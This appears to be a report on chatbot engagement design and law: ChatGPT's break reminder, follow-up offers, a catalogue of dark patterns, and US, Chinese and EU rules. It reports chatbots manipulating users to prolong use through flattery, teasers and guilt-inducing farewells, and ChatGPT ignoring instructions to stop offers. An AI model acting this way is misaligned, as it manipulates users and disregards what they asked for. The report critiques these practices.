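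Search Engine Journal also reports that OpenAI found its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. These are relative reductions, so if half of the replies to such users had been unsatisfactory, a 70% reduction would still leave 15% unsatisfactory. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews of replies, so they don't show whether anyone became less reliant on ChatGPT.

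### The break reminder

Since August 2025, OpenAI has sometimes interrupted long ChatGPT sessions with a pop-up to ask whether this is a good time for a break. In the version it announced, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

The pop-up appears before the user's next message and makes them decide whether to continue, which they may have been doing out of habit. This could strengthen the check that comes from users having to start each exchange themselves. But it doesn't change the answers that kept the user there, and it appears only in long sessions. Someone who opens the app fifteen times in an evening, for two minutes each time, to ask about the same headache might never see it.

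The reminder's buttons have drawn criticism. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, point out that "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while "This was helpful" is small text that doesn't clearly offer a way out. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* adds that neither button suits a person who wants a break but didn't find the chat helpful. It also isn't clear whether "this" means the chat or the reminder. A "Take a break" button would have been just as easy to make, though users can still close the app without responding to the reminder.

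OpenAI's announcement gave no figures on whether the reminder gets people to stop, and 9to5Mac was sceptical for that reason in *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". That is an odd standard for an interruption, because the reminder that stops the most people may also be the most annoying.

To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could show it to a random half of the people in long sessions, then compare how much each half used ChatGPT over the next week. Comparing only the length of that session could mislead, since someone might take the suggested break and return ten minutes later.

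Even a short break could be worthwhile if the person came back to a new chat. OpenAI said in a 2025 statement, quoted by 404 Media, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

Some companion apps instead encourage users to return often. Replika, for example, rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. Joshi and colleagues don't think such features are always harmful, but they want users to be able to turn them off. Daily rewards also affect whether users come back the next day, which break reminders hardly influence.

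### Settings for follow-up questions

ChatGPT has had a setting called "Show follow-up suggestions in chats". In August 2025, the user who wrote the petition *Remove Follow-Up Questions from ChatGPT* complained that turning it off seemed to work only in temporary chats. The user said that answers in ordinary chats still ended with questions, such as whether they wanted to compare two generations of chatbots, and that changing the personality settings didn't help.

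This is one person's account, though it resembles the teacher's complaint about GPT-5.6 a year later. The setting probably controls only the suggestions shown beneath an answer, not offers in the answer's text.

Custom instructions should work better, because they are part of the model's input. They should also take priority under OpenAI's Model Spec, which lets a user's instructions override its guidelines on style. ChatGPT is failing to follow the spec if it keeps suggesting next steps after a user tells it to stop.

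Outsiders wouldn't need OpenAI's help to measure how often this happens. They could send ChatGPT the same 200 requests with and without the instruction, then count the answers that end with an offer. If 120 did so without the instruction and 100 with it, the instruction would be nearly useless. If only five did so with the instruction, complaints like the teacher's would look more like rare failures.

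ChatGPT's users can also adjust its warmth and use of emojis, according to OpenAI's release notes from January 2026. Turning the warmth down might help users catch wrong answers, because Yazan and colleagues found that a warmer style made people more likely to accept them. But people who trust the chatbot because it is warm have little reason to change the setting.

Settings generally help only the people who look for them. Joshi and colleagues note that most people tend to keep the default a company chooses. A company could test whether users value closing offers by turning them off by default and counting how many people turn them on.

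Changing a setting can also cause unexpected harm. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's data consent option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the whole chat history.

### A catalogue of dark patterns

A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine people's autonomy or wellbeing, such as a website making cookies easy to accept but tedious to refuse. In a May 2026 study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, Joshi and colleagues collected hundreds of dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology. They kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples in current products. Their final list has 37 patterns in five categories.

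| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Meta AI promises to keep a user's secret, although company staff may be able to read chats |
| Misleading information | Replika advertises a companion "that truly cares" |
| Reducing autonomy to increase engagement | ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser |
| False social and emotional connection | The companion app Cute AI labels the button for leaving "still leave cruelly" |
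| Pressure to spend money | Replika sends blurred "romantic selfies", then suggests upgrading |

Joshi and colleagues compare closing offers and teasers to infinite scrolling on social media, which removes the natural end of a page. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's user has to reply before anything more appears. But both designs remove a point at which someone might otherwise have stopped.

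The study doesn't measure how common the patterns are or how they affect people. Its examples show that a chatbot can behave in a certain way, but the same prompt might produce a different response the next day. Some of the 37 patterns are only possibilities. For instance, the researchers had no evidence that chatbot companies deliberately target people at vulnerable moments.

The categories are also broad enough to include good service. When the researchers asked which furniture would suit a feng shui design, ChatGPT and Claude both asked for the room's dimensions, the current furniture and the budget, as an interior designer would have. The study presents this as an example of getting people to share more than they intended, though it accepts that such questions can be useful.

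Luria replied, in an interview with 404 Media, that most of the patterns are small but "add up". That is plausible, especially for someone who uses a chatbot every day. But a list of examples can't show how large their combined effect is, or whether people would use a chatbot less without these patterns.

The study is more useful as a guide to what a company could change. Joshi and colleagues count a pattern even if it is unintentional, since a model can pick one up in training. They argue that design still matters because some platforms show a pattern and others don't. The farewell tests by De Freitas and colleagues support this, as Flourish used no manipulative replies. Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks in conversation, easy exits, summaries of how much time people have spent, and simulated emotion only for users who ask for it.

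### What a single conversation can't show

Benchmarks can measure how often chatbots use engagement hooks, which a list of examples can't. The test of 26 models by Huang and colleagues, for instance, included a rule against such hooks. These tests are easy to repeat and apply the same criteria to every model, so they can show whether a new version uses more hooks than the last. But they score what a chatbot writes, and further evidence is needed to connect that with how often people return.

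Regular users can see many hooks even when the rate per reply is low. If 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a hook, a test of a single reply would miss the problem 95% of the time. In a conversation with 20 replies, the chance of at least one hook is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the replies are independent. The chance could be higher if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

A benchmark could also rank chatbots in the wrong order. The Chai version with the longest conversations might have scored worst on a test that counted only attempts to prolong the chat, although the versions using the other two reward models brought back more users. A chatbot that made no such attempts could still bring people back every day by agreeing with them or by being useful.

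Test accounts usually lack a history, whereas a real user may have months of saved memories that a model could use to work out what that person responds to. A benchmark that uses the same opening message for everyone might therefore miss a hook that a chatbot uses on only one kind of person, much as standard tests missed the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

Researchers could get closer to real use by simulating a user over several weeks, with memory switched on and gaps between sessions. They could check, for example, whether the chatbot brings up unfinished topics or becomes clingier after an absence. But a simulated user's decision to return would only be a guess at whether a real person would.

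### What outsiders would need to see

The best evidence of whether a rule against seeking engagement has any effect is in the companies' own records. Outsiders would need to know which measures a company used to choose a release and how much weight it gave to each. Even if a model passes every published test, the company may have chosen it because more users returned to it than to the alternatives.

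Results for the versions that a company rejected would be especially informative. Suppose 41% of users return to version A after a month and 40% return to version B, but people who used B are more likely to say later that its advice turned out well. If the company releases B, it has accepted a slightly lower return rate to keep its commitment to users' benefit. If it releases A, outsiders can ask what it means by "beneficial".

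They would also need results from trials that only the company can run, such as tests of the break reminder or of answers with and without closing offers. The company would need to report results for the heaviest users separately. A reminder that shortened the average session by 2% might have no effect on someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, or might work only on people who were about to leave anyway.

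A company may have good reasons not to publish all of this, since competitors could learn from its tests and users' records are private. It could still let independent researchers examine the data under an agreement that keeps both confidential. They would need access to the tests that went badly as well as those the company announced.

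## What do laws require of chatbots that try to keep people using them?

US states passed 16 of about 100 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. Most of the bills require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Fewer rules limit what a chatbot can do to keep someone talking. The main American ones protect only minors, while China's also protect adults.

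### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York passed the first of these laws in 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, covers "AI companions". These are systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to count as an AI companion.

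The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines them similarly. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) are closer to New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls the California and Washington definitions broader because they depend on what a chatbot can do.

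It isn't clear whether any of these laws covers ChatGPT. ChatGPT can remember its users, and many people confide in it, so it may fit the broader definitions. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, which doesn't describe ChatGPT. But JCOTS notes a concern that the long lists of exemptions in such laws may exclude mainstream chatbots. The law firm Crowell & Moring had the opposite worry, warning in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that California's bill might cover a hotel's virtual concierge if the hotel hoped guests would enjoy talking to it.

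The answer matters because most people who use AI for emotional support don't use a companion app. JCOTS cites a British government report in which only 5% of these users used a chatbot marketed for companionship.

China's rules cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft left it unclear whether this meant only companions or nearly all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final version excludes customer service, work assistants, education and services that answer factual questions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China.

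Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems of every kind, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

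| Law | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day, in suits by the state |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater |
| Hawaii | 14 July 2026 | Enforcement under consumer law, with no private suits |
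| China | 15 July 2026 | Fines of up to about $30,000, and orders to stop the service |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Users can sue for up to triple damages, capped at $25,000 |

Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* gives the Washington figure. Small sums per violation can add up. If an app broke Oregon's law once with each of 10,000 minors, and each minor could show an injury, damages would total at least $10 million. In China, the largest fine would have little effect on a big company, but an order to stop the service would do real harm to its business.

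The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in late 2026. The proposal would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

### Notices and timed reminders

New York requires operators to tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear when a conversation starts, though this is required only once a day, and at least every three hours as the conversation continues. It doesn't have to suggest a break.

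California requires a notice to adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Oregon requires much the same reminder for minors. Washington requires notices every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, but these don't have to mention a break.

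Hawaii lets operators choose how to tell minors that they are talking to AI. Operators can either send a notice at the start and then hourly reminders to take a break, or display a permanent label, in which case they don't have to suggest breaks.

In China, providers must show a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use to people who seem excessively dependent.

Notices that a chatbot isn't human may slightly discourage use, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to return to an AI than to what they thought was a human.

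Few people will ever use a chatbot long enough to see a three-hour reminder. Even on Talkie, reported use averages 70 minutes a day, well short of the two hours that trigger a reminder in China.

A newer California law, SB 1119, can end a minor's chatbot session instead of interrupting it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots. The June version of the bill set a default limit of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Legislators amended the bill again in August, so the final limits may differ.

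A time limit works even if the chatbot's answers have made the child want to continue, but the child can still open a different chatbot after reaching it.

### Banned techniques

Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The duty applies if the operator knows that the user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. The law lists eight examples:

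- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete their account
- outputs designed to isolate the user from family and friends or make them rely only on the chatbot
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
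- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told legislators that an earlier version of the list left out the most powerful technique, a chatbot calling itself "I". The final list leaves it out too. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus also argued that a notice every three hours couldn't counter a steady stream of first-person language.

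Oregon's ban is narrower. If an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating distress, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when the user wants to leave. Hawaii's much broader wording prohibits operators from letting a companion "generate outputs to discourage disengagement" when they know or are reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

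In China, chatbot providers may not cater excessively to users of any age, induce emotional dependency or addiction in them, or manipulate their emotions to get them to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. When any user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Minors also may not have virtual partners or family members.

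### Rewards for engagement

Oregon bans giving minors rewards or affirmations to reinforce their behaviour or maximise the time they spend with a companion chatbot. Hawaii bans only points and similar rewards given at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days might break Oregon's rule if minors received them, but probably not Hawaii's, because users know when to expect them.

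California considered a similar rule but left it out of the final law. A July 2025 draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards.

All these rules concern rewards given to users. They don't forbid a company from rewarding a model during training for engaging replies, as Meta did with its AI characters.

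The June version of SB 1119 came closer to covering this by requiring operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and called it excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the child's autonomy or choices. Under that definition, a company couldn't excuse flattery by showing that nobody had intended it. But a prosecutor would need evidence that the flattery's main effect was to increase engagement, and the best evidence would probably be in the company's own product tests.

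### Reports, inquiries and lawsuits

The reports that state laws require are mostly about suicide. From 1 July 2027, operators in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish similar information, and Hawaii's annual reports begin in 2028. None of these states requires companies to report how often people return or how they chose which model to release.

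Chinese providers must submit a safety assessment to regulators before launching a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment must cover how long people use the service.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about their chatbots. The FTC, as quoted by JCOTS, wanted to know how the companies evaluate the safety of chatbots "when acting as companions" and how they limit harm to children. It also asked how they make money from user engagement. Such an inquiry doesn't set rules, but it can obtain records that independent researchers can't see.

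The 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI seem to be mainly about misleading claims. According to JCOTS, Florida's June suit alleges that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT led people to think it had clinical expertise. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. Kentucky's January suit against Character.AI is more directly about engagement, since it alleges that the company used addictive design to hook minors. JCOTS also cites a precedent from social media, a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design.

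### Applying the laws to three cases

The table applies the laws to a teaser in a general assistant, a guilt-inducing farewell in a companion app, and a company's decision to release whichever model brings back the most users. The answers are interpretations of the laws, and courts could disagree.

| Law | Teaser | Guilt-inducing farewell | Selection by return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No | No | No |
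| California, SB 243 | No | No | No |
| Washington | Probably not | Yes, for minors | No |
| Oregon | No | Yes, for minors | No |
| Hawaii | Only if the assistant counts as a companion, and for minors | Yes, for minors | No |
| China | No | Yes, for everyone | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Not directly |

These rules mostly don't cover teasers because lawmakers wrote them with emotional relationships in mind. Even if Washington's law covers ChatGPT, a hint about a haircut mistake doesn't prolong an emotional relationship. It is also far from causing the significant harm that the EU's ban requires. A teaser about a warning sign of a heart attack might meet that standard if it kept someone chatting when they should have called an ambulance. According to the introduction to the AI Act, the provider need not have intended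 the harm.

The laws deal best with guilt-inducing farewells. They are weaker against the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiments, which was to arouse curiosity with a line like "I want to say one more thing." Oregon's ban on simulated distress and appeals to guilt or sympathy probably doesn't cover this tactic, but Hawaii's ban on discouraging disengagement and China's ban on obstructing exit probably do. The bans in Washington, Oregon and Hawaii also don't protect adults, and the participants in those experiments were adults.

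No law in the table forbids a company from choosing a model based on how often users return. Article 5 and China's ban on inducing addiction could still apply to the resulting chatbot. Records of the choice might also serve as evidence in a lawsuit. If internal messages showed that a company released a version because its praise kept teenagers coming back, they would help prove the purpose that Oregon's rule on affirmations requires. Purpose would be much harder to prove if nobody at the company had asked why teenagers came back, so a rule that depends on purpose gives companies a reason not to investigate.

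### Is there enough evidence to legislate?

JCOTS recommends legislation although it reports little scientific evidence of general causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. Many studies are small, short or unrepresentative. Products change quickly, and a chatbot's effects are difficult to separate from everything else in a person's life.

The farewell experiments are better evidence that design can prolong use, but they didn't show that the extra minutes harmed anyone.

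The commission gives several reasons to act anyway. Some people have suffered extreme harm, and it says governments have regulated other unsafe products based on individual cases. Voluntary measures by social media companies mostly failed. Better evidence may also take a long time to gather because companies hold much of the data.

These are good reasons to require crisis protocols and more disclosure, but weaker reasons to require any particular design limit, such as a break reminder every three hours, because they don't show that the limit would work. JCOTS partly addresses this by proposing that Virginia review the data a year after passing a law.

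Its proposals would go further than most existing state laws. They would cover all chatbots except those shown to be safe or those with certain built-in limits. Adults as well as minors would get break reminders every two hours, a summary of their use after each session, and a way to leave a chat that is no harder than continuing it. Follow-on questions could be off by default, which would affect the offers that assistants such as ChatGPT make at the end of their replies. Virginia's legislature hasn't enacted any of these proposals. It considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and sent both to the commission for study.

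### Objections and replies

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that some critics want a single national standard instead of a different law in each state, but adds that the states may be converging on similar rules. Their rules on reminders, for example, still differ enough to matter. By August 2026, Congress had passed no chatbot law, although the House had approved a bill that included break reminders for minors after three hours.

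Vagueness is a more serious problem, because an operator can't easily tell when praise becomes "excessive" or when catering to a user goes too far. JCOTS points out that the states lack a technical agency that could clarify such terms. Naming specific techniques, as Washington does, makes a law easier to follow, but companies can use techniques that aren't on the list. Hawaii's broad wording can cover those techniques but leaves more for courts to decide.

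JCOTS says people disagree about whether a chatbot's outputs count as protected speech in the United States. Even if the outputs aren't protected, users may have a right to hear them. The commission recommends that laws target design instead of content. This works well for a time limit or an exit button, but less well for a guilt-inducing farewell, which a law can ban only by restricting what the chatbot writes.

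Laws that protect only minors avoid restricting adults, but they depend on operators working out who is a minor. California's SB 243 applies its extra duties only when an operator knows that a user is under 18, so an operator can escape them by not finding out users' ages. Stricter age checks would close this gap, but they could mean collecting identity documents from everyone, which Hawaii's legislature wanted to avoid.

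The last objection is that these rules could remove things that help people. JCOTS accepts that follow-up questions can help users learn what a chatbot can do. Washington's ban on prompting minors to return for emotional support could also stop a well-designed mental health app from checking on a depressed teenager the next morning. A broader California bill raised the same concern because it would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025, saying he wanted a law that let young people use AI safely.

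One reply is to turn such features off by default and let people choose, which is the approach JCOTS favours. Adults could still turn on a jealous character if they enjoy one, and people who like offers at the end of replies could have them. This protects people who never open the settings, but it does less for someone who turns the character on and later finds it hard to leave.
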